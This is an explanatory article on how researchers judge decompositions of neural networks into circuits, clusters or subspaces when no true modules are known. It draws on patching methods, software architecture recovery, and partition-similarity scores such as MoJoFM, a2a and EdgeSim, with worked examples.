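# How to judge a decomposition of a neural network when nobody knows its true modules

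## What is a decomposition of a neural network, and why is there no answer key?

A decomposition of a neural network is a proposed division of the network into parts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, propose decompositions because a whole network is too large to understand at once. If the parts have separate jobs, people can study them one at a time. Calling a part a module means claiming that it does a job of its own. Such claims are hard to check because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, without producing a plan that shows which division is right.

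A neural network consists of units, or neurons. Each unit computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. Connections carry activations from one unit to another, and each connection has a weight that multiplies the activation it carries. Units are usually arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. In the simplest arrangement, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next layer.

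Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them with attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which act on each position separately. Each of these components takes its input from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. At the end, the model turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

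Researchers draw all this as a graph. The nodes may be single neurons or, more coarsely, whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one enters the input of the other. Because the residual stream is a sum, every component has an edge to every later component, so the number of edges grows quickly. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 32,491 edges according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Researchers choose the graph's level of detail before they divide anything. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that one could equally split each head into smaller pieces or give every token position its own node.

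### Partitions, circuits and subspaces

The word "decomposition" covers three different objects, and a test that suits one of them can be meaningless for another.

A partition puts every unit in exactly one group, so researchers can add up the connection weights within and between groups, or compare the partition with another partition of the same units or with partitions of a network with shuffled weights. None of these tests measures behaviour. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) defines modularity by patterns of connection, which leaves open whether the resulting subnetworks do different things. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) therefore separates structural modules, defined from the weights, from functional modules, defined from activations and the information in them, but it is unclear how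 the two relate.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, someone claims, carries out one behaviour. In a much-studied example, indirect object identification, the model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave some milk to" and should supply "Mary". Each behaviour has its own circuit, though two circuits may share an attention head, and much of the network may belong to neither. Definitions differ on whether a circuit must be minimal. Hanna and colleagues describe it as the minimal subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, accept that what counts as the circuit depends partly on the method used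 to find it.

The natural test of a circuit is whether the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled, which researchers call faithfulness. To compare two circuits, they often use Jaccard overlap, which is the number of elements the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. If one circuit has 60 edges, another has 50, and they share 40, then 70 edges are in at least one circuit and the overlap is 40/70, or about 0.57. Scores designed for partitions cannot be applied directly to circuits, because a circuit leaves most of the network unassigned.

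The third object is a division of activity into subspaces. Suppose a layer has two units with activations x and y, and later layers use only x + y for one purpose and only x − y for another. The layer then holds two separate quantities, but each depends on both units, so no grouping of the units can separate them without first rotating the axes.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) does this for real models. The method learns a rotation of the activation space and then splits the rotated coordinates into groups, each of which defines a subspace. Facts that exclude one another can share a subspace. For example, if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it cannot be Bob. Within the right subspace, the activations should therefore bunch along a few lines, so the method looks for the rotation that brings each data point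 closest to its nearest neighbour inside each subspace. It merges two subspaces when they still carry too much information about each other.

Huang and Hahn test such a result by overwriting the activity in one subspace at a time and checking whether the effect of changing one piece of information is concentrated in a single subspace. Counting shared neurons would not work, because each new axis may mix all the old ones. On five tests drawn from known circuits in GPT-2 small, their division had an average concentration score of 0.71, compared with 0.21 for both a random rotation and the original, unrotated axes.

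It is still unclear which axes to use in general. Many researchers now work with features, which are directions in activation space that they hope a person can interpret. They often extract these with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation pattern as a combination of a few features from a long list. Anthropic (2025) describes first finding features and then finding the circuits through which they interact. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the ordinary neurons in MLP blocks are as sparse a basis as those features, so starting with neurons is not obviously a mistake.

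### Ablation and activation patching

Most tests of what a component does involve interfering with it. In ablation, the experimenter removes or overwrites part of a network's activity and records how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning in the network. Zero ablation may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which can break the output even if the component was unimportant.

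Both kinds of ablation are blunt. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations also carry the facts that the text is English and that it states a location. Removing a component that handles any of these may spoil the answer. Activation patching narrows the question by borrowing activations from a second, carefully matched prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example it goes like this:

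1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation, such as the output of the MLP block in one layer, with the saved value from the Louvre run.
3. See how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
4. Repeat for each layer or component of interest.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", the swapped activations depend on which landmark the prompt names. Swapping in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate activations that depend on the prompt's language. What the experiment can detect therefore depends on the choice of prompts, and it will miss components that respond the same way to both prompts, even if they are important.

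The direction of the swap also affects which components an experiment finds. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to find which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to find which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logical example to show that the two methods can find different components. If component C gives the right output only when A and B are both clean, denoising either A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Denoising therefore finds only C, while noising finds all three. If C instead needs only one of A and B to be clean, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C.

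This is a reason to interpret negative results carefully. When two components are both needed, each carries part of the information, and patching either one alone changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, describes a denoising-style experiment with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum and takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That inference fails if the patched component is one of two that are needed together.

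### How researchers find circuits automatically

Patching tens of thousands of edges by hand is impractical, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search with Automatic Circuit DisCovery, called ACDC (circuits) here. The researcher supplies a graph of the model, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold. The algorithm starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces the activation on each edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measures how much this increases the difference between the output and the intact model's output. This difference is usually measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the increase is below the threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the edge. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

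On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC, a method for finding circuits, kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. But the result depends partly on arbitrary choices. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and the order of testing can matter because each test uses a graph that earlier tests have already pruned. Conmy and colleagues observed this order effect in one case.

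Edge attribution patching, or EAP, saves time by estimating the effect of each patch without performing it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's loss (a number that is higher when performance is worse) changes as an activation changes. If z is the activation on an edge for the clean prompt and z′ its value for the corrupted one, then

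EAP score = (z′ − z) · (gradient of the loss at the clean prompt).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give scores for every edge, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. These scores only roughly estimate the true effects of patching. On one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two (R² = 0.27). But on average across their tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had already found. So a method can agree with earlier human work without measuring individual effects accurately.

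One weakness of EAP is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point. The loss may be flat at the clean prompt and steep a little way off, in which case an important edge gets a score near zero. With KL divergence as the loss this always happens, since the model's output at the clean prompt is identical to itself. Hanna and colleagues therefore combine EAP with integrated gradients, which gives EAP-IG:

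EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (average gradient at m points between the corrupted and the clean prompt).

The points lie on a straight line between the numerical representations of the two prompts. Five of them were enough in practice.

### How clustering produces a partition

Clustering methods don't need a particular behaviour to start from. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) use only the weights. They treat each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an undirected edge, then look for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. They measure this with the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, they divide the total weight of the edges that leave it by the sum of its neurons' degrees, then add up the results. A neuron's degree is the total weight of all its edges. A low n-cut means the groups are well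 separated and roughly balanced in size.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering. This method uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give each unit coordinates, so that strongly connected units tend to lie close together. It then groups nearby units. The researcher sets the number of groups in advance, and Filan and colleagues mostly used twelve.

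Lange and colleagues instead group units by similarity, one layer at a time. Two units may be similar "upstream", because their activations rise and fall together across inputs or respond to the same small changes in an input, or "downstream", because they affect the network's output or its loss in related ways. Once every pair has a similarity score, an algorithm looks for groups whose members are more alike than expected by chance.

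Amer and Maul also caution that a partitioning algorithm that takes the number of groups as an input will return that many groups even when the graph has no real divisions. Getting twelve clusters from such an algorithm is therefore not evidence that the graph has twelve.

### The same problem in software

Software engineers faced a version of this problem when they had to maintain large programs with missing or outdated documentation. Architecture recovery is the attempt to infer a program's high-level modules from its source code. Lakhotia notes in *Architecture recovery techniques* that people often use "architecture" to mean a partition of a software system into modules. Usually, each source file is a node in a graph, an edge means that one file depends on another, and the clusters an algorithm finds are the proposed modules.

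Recovering a software system's architecture closely resembles decomposing a neural network in several respects. Both start with a graph that can be grouped in an enormous number of ways, and no reliable document shows which grouping is right. Even the graph's edges depend on what the analyst counts as a dependency. In *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques*, Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2017) extracted 1,183,799 dependencies from the Chromium web browser by recording which files include which others, but only 297,530 by recording which files use a function or variable from another.

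*ACDC* (Tzerpos and Holt, 2000) introduced the Algorithm for Comprehension-Driven Clustering, which is widely used in this field and has no connection with ACDC (circuits). ACDC (software) sorts the files of a program into groups, while ACDC (circuits) discards the edges that one behaviour does not need. To form the groups, ACDC (software) looks for patterns that developers use when they describe a system. The main one is a dominator, a file through which every path to certain other files must pass, and the algorithm groups the dominator with those files. It then assigns each leftover file to the cluster that depends on it most, a step that York University's *ACDC Algorithm* page calls orphan adoption.

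The analogy with software is limited because a program has authors who can be asked what its parts are for. Lutellier and colleagues showed a Chromium developer the clusters produced by the software tool ACDC, and the developer said most of them made no sense. They then spent two years meeting and corresponding with Chromium's developers to get an architecture that a main developer would certify. This answer key is imperfect, since the paper acknowledges that different recoverers and developers might arrive at different architectures, but it was judged by someone who knew what the parts were for. The people who train a neural network choose its layers and data but don't assign jobs to particular units. A unit also has only its position to identify it, whereas a source file has a name, a directory and perhaps some comments.

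### Eight units, two partitions

Some graphs have no single best clustering. Mitchell and Mancoridis, in *CRAFT*, give an example with five software modules. M1 belongs with M2, M4 belongs with M5, and M3 connects equally well to either pair. When they clustered the modules 100 times, M3 joined the first pair in 57 runs and the second in 43.

A slightly larger, made-up example shows the same difficulty in a neural network. Units 1, 3, 5 and 7 form the first layer, and units 2, 4, 6 and 8 form the second. Unit 1 feeds units 8 and 2, unit 3 feeds 2 and 4, unit 5 feeds 4 and 6, and unit 7 feeds 6 and 8, so the eight connections form a ring. Every weight is 1, and every unit adds up its inputs. Input L goes to units 1 and 3, and input R goes to units 5 and 7. Output Y is the sum of units 4 and 6, and output Z is the sum of units 2 and 8. When L and R are both 1, Y and Z are both 4.

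| | Input partition | Output partition |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8} | {3, 4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 1, 2} |
| Connections between groups | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| n-cut, counting only the ring | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero ablation of the first group | Y falls to 2, Z to 1 | Y falls to 0, Z to 3 |
| Setting L to 0 | silences 3 units in the first group, none in the second | silences 1 unit in the first group, 2 in the second |

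The wiring gives no reason to prefer either partition, because both have the lowest n-cut of any division into two groups. Someone interested in what the units respond to would pick the input partition, because switching off L silences most of one group and barely affects the other. Someone interested in what the units bring about would pick the output partition, because ablating its first group destroys Y and leaves most of Z. Any group from one partition shares two units with any group from the other, which is the average for two groups of four drawn at random from eight units. Each such pair of groups contains six distinct units, so every Jaccard overlap is 1/3.

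If a programmer had written these eight units as eight source files, we could ask them which split they intended. Training could produce the same weights, and therefore the same numbers in the table, without anyone intending a split.

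## What can serve as a reference decomposition?

A reference decomposition is the standard against which researchers score other decompositions. Software engineers often call theirs a "ground-truth architecture", although people decide what counts as the truth. They have made references by asking a program's developers, by having several engineers study the code until they agree, and by reading the modules off the directory tree. The effort required has ranged from almost none to two years of meetings.

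### Asking the developers

Developers rarely have time to write down the architecture of a large program, so Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2012) split the work between two people. A recoverer does most of it, and a certifier, who is an architect or engineer of the system, checks the result. The recoverer first gathers principles about the program and its field, then runs a generic recovery technique on the source code to get a draft. The recoverer regroups the draft to fit those principles, picks out utility components, and then makes the changes the certifier suggests. This saves the certifier time, but an algorithm has shaped the draft before anyone with inside knowledge sees it.

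*Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures* (Garcia, Krka and colleagues, 2013) describes producing such architectures for four open-source systems, with limited but critical help from the systems' engineers. Lutellier and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that project, put the mean time at 107 hours per system, across seven systems of 70,000 to 280,000 lines of code.

A developer of Chromium, which has nearly ten million lines of code, rejected the clusters produced by the ACDC software and suggested starting from the project's own modules. Lutellier and colleagues built a draft reference decomposition from the build files and folder layout, merging one module into another if the second module's folder contained all of the first's files. They then spent hundreds of hours correcting the draft. For example, the modules webkit_gpu and content_gpu were separate in the draft because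 they are in unrelated folders, but they belong together because both help display graphics-accelerated content. In meetings, a developer checked whether each cluster's name and files matched his understanding of the program.

The study used five references, and Purdue University's *Comparing Software Architecture Recovery Techniques Using Accurate Dependencies* offers them for reuse. The last column below gives the MoJoFM score for how closely each program's plain directory tree matches its reference. MoJoFM is based on how many single-file moves and group merges it takes to turn one partition into the other, and a score of 100 means the two are identical.

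| Program | Lines of code | Files | Groups in the reference | Who approved it | Directory tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 10 million | 18,698 | 67 | a main developer | 69 |
| ITK (image analysis) | 1 million | 7,310 | 11 | a lead developer | 59 |
| Bash (command shell) | 115,000 | 373 | 14 | its sole maintainer | 57 |
| Hadoop (data processing) | 87,000 | 591 | 67 | the project's developers | 63 |
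| ArchStudio (software design) | 55,000 | 604 | 57 | its primary architect | 88 |

In the references that developers approved, groups average about 665 files for ITK and about 9 for Hadoop. An algorithm that always made groups of 50 files would be too fine for ITK and too coarse for Hadoop. The form of a reference can also depend on what researchers plan to compare it with. The finished Chromium architecture had modules inside modules, but Lutellier and colleagues flattened it because most recovery algorithms produce a flat partition.

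### Getting engineers to agree

*A Framework for Experimental Evaluation of Clustering Techniques* (Koschke and Eisenbarth, 2000) describes reference decompositions made by engineers who need not have written the program. Each component is a small set of routines, global variables and data types that belong together. Each engineer gets the source code, a summary of its connections and guidelines that should not favour any particular clustering technique. The organisers merge the engineers' answers, have at least two participants check the result and keep only the components on which they can reach consensus. Koschke and Eisenbarth had references for four C programs totalling 120,000 lines.

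Koschke and Eisenbarth report an experiment by their colleague Jean-François Girard that tested whether different engineers would find the same components. Girard gave four software engineers the same part of a system and compared their answers. The average agreement was 0.75 out of 1, which Koschke and Eisenbarth considered good enough for the references to be used. However, when an engineer seemed to have broken their own stated procedure, Girard asked them to revise either the procedure or the result. He also went back over components they had marked as uncertain. Without these corrections, the engineers might have agreed less.

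An algorithm that scores 0.75 against one engineer's decomposition, on the same measure, may be doing as well as a second engineer would, so the remaining quarter cannot simply be counted as error. Koschke and Eisenbarth recommend recording who made each reference, whether they had written the program, how long they had, whether they covered the whole program and whether anyone reviewed the result.

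### Using the directory tree

Wu, Hassan and Holt (2005), in *Comparison of Clustering Algorithms in the Context of Software Evolution*, needed references for about 70 monthly versions of each of five programs, far too many to certify by hand. They generated them from the folders in four steps:

1. Treat the directory structure as a hierarchy of subsystems.
2. Move each header file, which declares functions, into the subsystem with the file that implements them.
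3. Merge any subsystem with fewer than five files into its parent.
4. Flatten the hierarchy, so that each remaining subsystem becomes one group.

Wu and colleagues expected their reference decompositions to match the developers' own picture of a well-organised program. One of their examples was the database PostgreSQL, whose six core members strictly control the source tree. All six clustering algorithms they tested matched the references poorly, but they acknowledge that the way they built the references may be biased towards the structure as implemented.

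The table gives some idea of the risk. A plain directory tree is close to the certified reference for ArchStudio but much further from the one for Bash. The cleaned-up trees of Wu and colleagues might do better. Chromium's score of 69 is probably inflated, because its certified reference was based on the folder layout.

### What gives a reference its authority?

A certifier's approval counts because the certifier knows things that the dependency graph does not contain, such as why a file exists. But a certifier who is correcting a draft may accept a grouping that they would never have proposed if they had started from scratch.

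Researchers disagree about how much a reference depends on the draft it started from. Link, Behnamghader and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance*, argue that a reference necessarily reflects the recovery method used to prepare it, which can favor that method when it is later graded against the reference. Lutellier and colleagues think the starting draft makes no difference to the final architecture. They cite the extensive manual checking and the fact that they made their drafts with the same general strategy as earlier recoveries. But that similarity weakens their argument, because comparing drafts made in much the same way shows little about what would happen with a very different one. A better test would be to certify the architecture of one program twice, with different certifiers starting from dissimilar drafts.

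Lutellier and colleagues accept that the certifiers might not agree either. This could be partly because "architecture" refers both to what people intended and to what they built. Link and colleagues point out that some design decisions never reach the code, and that the code also reflects decisions nobody consciously made. A developer might reasonably put a file where it was meant to go, while an engineer who knows only the code might put it somewhere else.

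### What could play the part for a neural network?

The closest equivalent of a directory tree is the network's architecture, which includes its layers, attention heads and, in a mixture-of-experts model, experts (parallel blocks among which a router distributes the tokens). Engineers fix these boundaries before training, so they are exact and already known, but even an "expert" has no assigned speciality. The boundaries are useful for choosing units, but they do not show which units work together.

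Researchers have mostly used circuits that others worked out by hand as the reference. They most often use the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the task of predicting the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The difference was 3.56 when averaged over all the examples.

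To find the components responsible, they introduced path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output everywhere. Path patching replaces it only along chosen routes to a chosen destination, which separates a head's direct effect from the effect it has through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards:

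- Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it to the output.
- Four heads in layers 7 and 8 influence where the name movers look. They steer them away from the repeated name, John, which leaves Mary.
- Earlier heads supply the information that John has appeared before. Some attend to the first "John" directly, and others, called induction heads, attend to the word after it, with help from heads that attend to the previous word.

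Two more heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues then knocked out all the name movers to check for anything they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added eight of these "backup name movers", bringing the circuit to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

When they replaced the activity of every other head with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They also tested completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from both should do similar damage. It did for sets of heads chosen at random and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so this standard example of a known circuit is incomplete.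 The circuit also leaves the MLP blocks unexplained, although the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first layer are knocked out.

The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small illustrates why architectural boundaries make poor references. Its name movers and the heads that direct their attention are each spread over two layers, so dividing the network by layer would split both classes. A head's function can also change with the task. Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit their output indicates the position of a name.

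### The hand-made circuit as an answer key

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues used this circuit and four others to grade ACDC, an algorithm for finding circuits. For indirect object identification, the reference circuit contained 1,041 edges. They ran the algorithm at many thresholds, counted the edges it correctly and wrongly included, and summarized the counts in one number, the area under the ROC curve. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

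ACDC, a circuit-finding algorithm, scored 0.869 when it judged each edge by KL divergence, but 0.589 when it used the logit difference. With KL divergence and zero ablation, it scored 0.539. The reference circuits were the same each time, so a single score depends on the settings as much as on the algorithm. Conmy and colleagues also warn that their ground truth is "not 100% reliable", since the people who found the circuits probably included some unnecessary edges and missed more important ones. They therefore added a test that doesn't require an earlier circuit. It measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output, given its number of edges.

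A more basic objection is that this kind of grading is circular. Researchers found the hand-made circuits largely by patching, and ACDC (circuits) automates the patching procedure they followed, so a high score may show only that a computer can repeat what people did. If patching components one at a time tends to miss backups, the researchers and the algorithm may miss the same ones, and their shared mistake will raise the score. A certified software architecture can have a similar problem if it started as the output of the algorithm being graded, but in that case a developer had the chance to reject that draft.

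The best reply is that Wang and colleagues had evidence besides patching. They used the name movers' weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also predicted that if the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name too would confuse it. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time after an extra sentence about Mary, but only 0.4% of the time after one about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, but the prediction could still have failed.

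Later interventions can also reveal what earlier ones missed. Knocking out the name movers exposed the backups, and the completeness test exposed a gap that remains. Using the same procedure does not guarantee agreement either. Wang and colleagues measured effects by logit difference, yet ACDC's circuit matched theirs much better when ACDC used KL divergence than when it used logit difference, partly because optimising for logit difference made it miss the heads that push against the right answer.

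This reply supports claims about what particular heads do much better than claims about which heads and edges belong to the circuit. Copying tests show that name movers copy names, but not that 26 is the right number of heads or that a particular edge belongs among the 1,041. Circuit-finding algorithms are graded on which heads and edges they include. The explanation of how the model identifies the indirect object therefore holds up fairly well against the objection, but a score against the list of edges still mostly measures agreement with earlier researchers.

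### How researchers treat these references in 2026

Methods are still commonly graded on whether they replicate earlier findings. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a method for finding circuits and begins its evaluation by testing whether the method can reproduce those from earlier work. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes indirect object identification as the most replicated task in the field. It checks six algorithms against the known heads for that task to confirm that they find the right components, not just a subgraph that scores well.

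The reference circuit varies between papers, however. *CircuitKIT* lists six types of head and leaves out the ones that push against the right answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 heads in six groups, omitting the eight backup heads from the original 26. Two methods graded against "the" circuit can therefore be compared with different lists of heads. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) starts from the published heads and searches for parts to add or delete, which is probably a better use for a circuit that failed its own completeness test.

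It is also unclear how well such a circuit applies to sentences other than those used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits found with edge attribution patching on several versions of the task, such as sentences in the passive or with three people. Faithfulness was often low when the wording changed. But for circuits limited to 5% of the edges, faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to only 0.40 even on the wording used to find them, so these results don't establish that the change of wording caused the low faithfulness.

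Haklay and colleagues examined the labels that researchers give to the parts of a circuit. They built an AI agent that runs experiments on each component and proposes what it does, then compared its answers with the published labels for six circuits. The agent did fairly well, and some of the disagreements raised doubts about the labels. For example, earlier researchers had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", but in 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might fit the original task but be misleading as a description of the head.

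Published labels are also a problem when grading an AI system, because it may have seen them in training. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that the model behind their agent, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reduces this risk by including a circuit published after the reported training cutoffs of the proprietary models it tests. Haklay and colleagues instead propose testing whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another, which requires no published labels, though they do not expect this to solve every problem they found.

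## How is agreement between two decompositions scored?

Once researchers have a reference decomposition, they need a score for how closely another decomposition, the candidate, matches it. Software engineers have proposed many such scores. Each penalizes different mistakes heavily, so two scores can rank the same candidates in opposite orders.

The eight-unit network from earlier is small enough to score by hand. Take its input partition, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, as the reference, and compare four candidates with it:

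- the lump, which puts all eight units in one group
- the pairs, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}
- the output partition, {3, 4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 1, 2}
- the singletons, which give each unit a group of its own

The pairs are too fine, but none crosses a reference boundary. The output partition has the right number of groups and the right sizes, but it splits each reference group in half.

### Counting pairs of units

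Pairwise precision and recall look at every pair of units and check whether each decomposition puts the two together:

precision = pairs together in both / pairs together in the candidate

recall = pairs together in both / pairs together in the reference

Eight units form 28 pairs, and the reference puts 12 of them together. The lump puts all 28 together, so its recall is 100% but its precision is 12/28, or 43%. The four pairs are all correct, so their precision is 100%, but they are only 4 of the reference's 12, so their recall is 33%.

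Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. *Embedding Software Intent* (2025) uses a related score, completeness, and sets it to 1 whenever a tool recovers only one module, so putting every file in one module would earn a perfect score. York University's *Evaluating Software Clustering* warns that precision and recall are also sensitive to the size and number of groups. A group of 100 files contains 4,950 pairs, while ten groups of 10 contain only 450 in total, so a few large groups can decide the result.

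### Counting moves

*MoJo* (Tzerpos and Holt, 1999) defines the distance between two partitions, MoJo(A, B), as the smallest number of moves and joins needed to turn A into B. A move transfers one unit to another group, which may be new, and a join merges two groups.

Turning the lump into the reference takes four moves, but the reverse takes one join. This asymmetry is deliberate because, according to York University, two groups can be joined in only one way, whereas the number of ways to split a group grows exponentially with its size. A candidate that is too fine has more detail than necessary, and a few joins repair it. MoJo has no split operation, so splitting a group takes one move for each unit in the smaller part.

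The original algorithm only approximated the distance. Wen and Tzerpos (2003), in *An optimal algorithm for MoJo distance*, showed how to calculate it exactly in polynomial time. Wen and Tzerpos (2004), in *An effectiveness measure for software clustering algorithms*, then turned it into a percentage, the MoJoFM score used earlier for directory trees:

MoJoFM = (1 − MoJo(candidate, reference) / largest MoJo distance from any partition to the reference) × 100%

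The largest possible distance to this reference is six, the number of joins the singletons need. The lump needs four moves and therefore scores 1 − 4/6, or 33%, while the pairs need two joins and score 67%. The output partition also needs four moves and scores 33%, although its mistakes are quite different from the lump's.

MoJoFM favours candidates with many small groups, especially in large programs, because each join adds so little to the distance. The reference for the image-analysis program ITK has 7,310 files in 11 groups. If a tool split those groups into fragments of ten files, it would produce about 731 groups, but about 720 joins would restore the reference. The largest possible distance is at least 7,299, so the tool would score about 90%. *Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* (2023) found the same bias in an experiment with nine well-separated clusters of data.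 When a standard algorithm divided the data into more than nine groups, MoJoFM stayed close to 100%.

MoJoFM also assumes that both decompositions contain the same units. Lutellier and colleagues point out that a tool could score 100% by returning a single group that contains only an invented file that is not in the program. This is probably because MoJo software compares only the units that appear in both decompositions, and here there are none to move. Lutellier and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in practice when they left out some kinds of dependency. Files disappeared from the recovered architectures, and MoJoFM became artificially high.

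Architecture-to-architecture similarity, or a2a, handles missing files by also counting the addition and removal of units and groups:

a2a = (1 − operations to turn the candidate into the reference / operations to build both from nothing) × 100%

Building the reference from nothing takes 18 operations, because it means creating two groups, adding eight units and moving each unit into its group. Building the lump takes 17, for a total of 35. Turning the lump into the reference takes five, one for the new group and four for the moves. The lump's a2a score is therefore 1 − 5/35, or 86%, and even the singletons score 71%.

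These high scores come from the denominator. If both partitions contain the same n units and relatively few groups, building both takes more than 4n operations, but turning one into the other takes at most about n, so the score cannot fall much below 75%, however bad the candidate is. In *Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion*, the average a2a scores of ten recovery tools ranged only from 80% to 87%, while their MoJoFM scores ranged from 25% to 61%. A three-point difference in a2a can therefore be substantial, and a score of 80% may be poor.

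### Matching whole groups

Cluster-to-cluster coverage, or c2c coverage, shows how many groups have a recognisable counterpart. For one group from each decomposition,

c2c = units in both groups / units in the larger group

Coverage is the percentage of groups whose best match exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, every group in the lump, the pairs and the output partition has a best match of exactly 50%, so all three candidates have a coverage of 100% with a threshold of 33%, and 0% with a threshold of 50%. Coverage can be almost as sensitive to the threshold on real programs. When Lutellier and colleagues ran the ACDC software on the Bash command shell, its coverage was 27% with a threshold of 50%, 77% with a threshold of 33%, and 93% with a threshold of 10%.

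Published coverage values can also differ because papers use different denominators. Lutellier and colleagues' printed formula counts matching groups in the candidate but divides by the number of groups in the reference. With a threshold of 33%, that would give the pairs a coverage of 200%. *Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* divides by the number of groups in the candidate instead, which gives 100%.

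The Koschke-Eisenbarth measure allows several small groups to match one large one. Two groups are a good match if their Jaccard overlap is at least a threshold, typically 0.7. They are an OK match if the overlap is lower but at least 70% of one group lies inside the other. The measure merges all the groups that match the same counterpart and then calculates

recall = total Jaccard overlap of the matches / (good matches + OK matches + unmatched reference groups)

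In the example, {1, 2} and {3, 4} both lie inside {1, 2, 3, 4}. Merging them gives exactly that set, so the overlap is 1 and the pairs score 100%. The singletons also score 100% because they merge in the same way. The lump scores 100% too, because the measure merges the two reference groups inside it. The output partition scores 0% because none of its groups has more than half its units inside a reference group.

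According to York University, the measure's flaws include giving singletons perfect scores and not penalizing the joining of groups. But Koschke and Eisenbarth acknowledged that this summary ignores how fine the groups are and any candidate groups that match nothing. They intended it to accompany separate counts of each kind of match and of the failures, and it is misleading when reported alone.

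### Counting connections

The scores so far ignore the connections between units. Mitchell and Mancoridis, in *Comparing the decompositions produced by software clustering algorithms using similarity measurements*, argue that taking them into account would give better measures. Their EdgeSim score checks whether both decompositions treat each connection the same way, either keeping it inside a group or letting it run between groups:

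EdgeSim = weight of connections treated the same way / total weight of connections × 100%

The example network has eight connections of equal weight. In the reference, six are inside groups and two run between groups. In the lump, all eight are inside, so it agrees with the reference on six and scores 75%. In the pairs, four are inside, and they agree with the reference on those four and on the two between groups, so they also score 75%. The output partition scores 50%.

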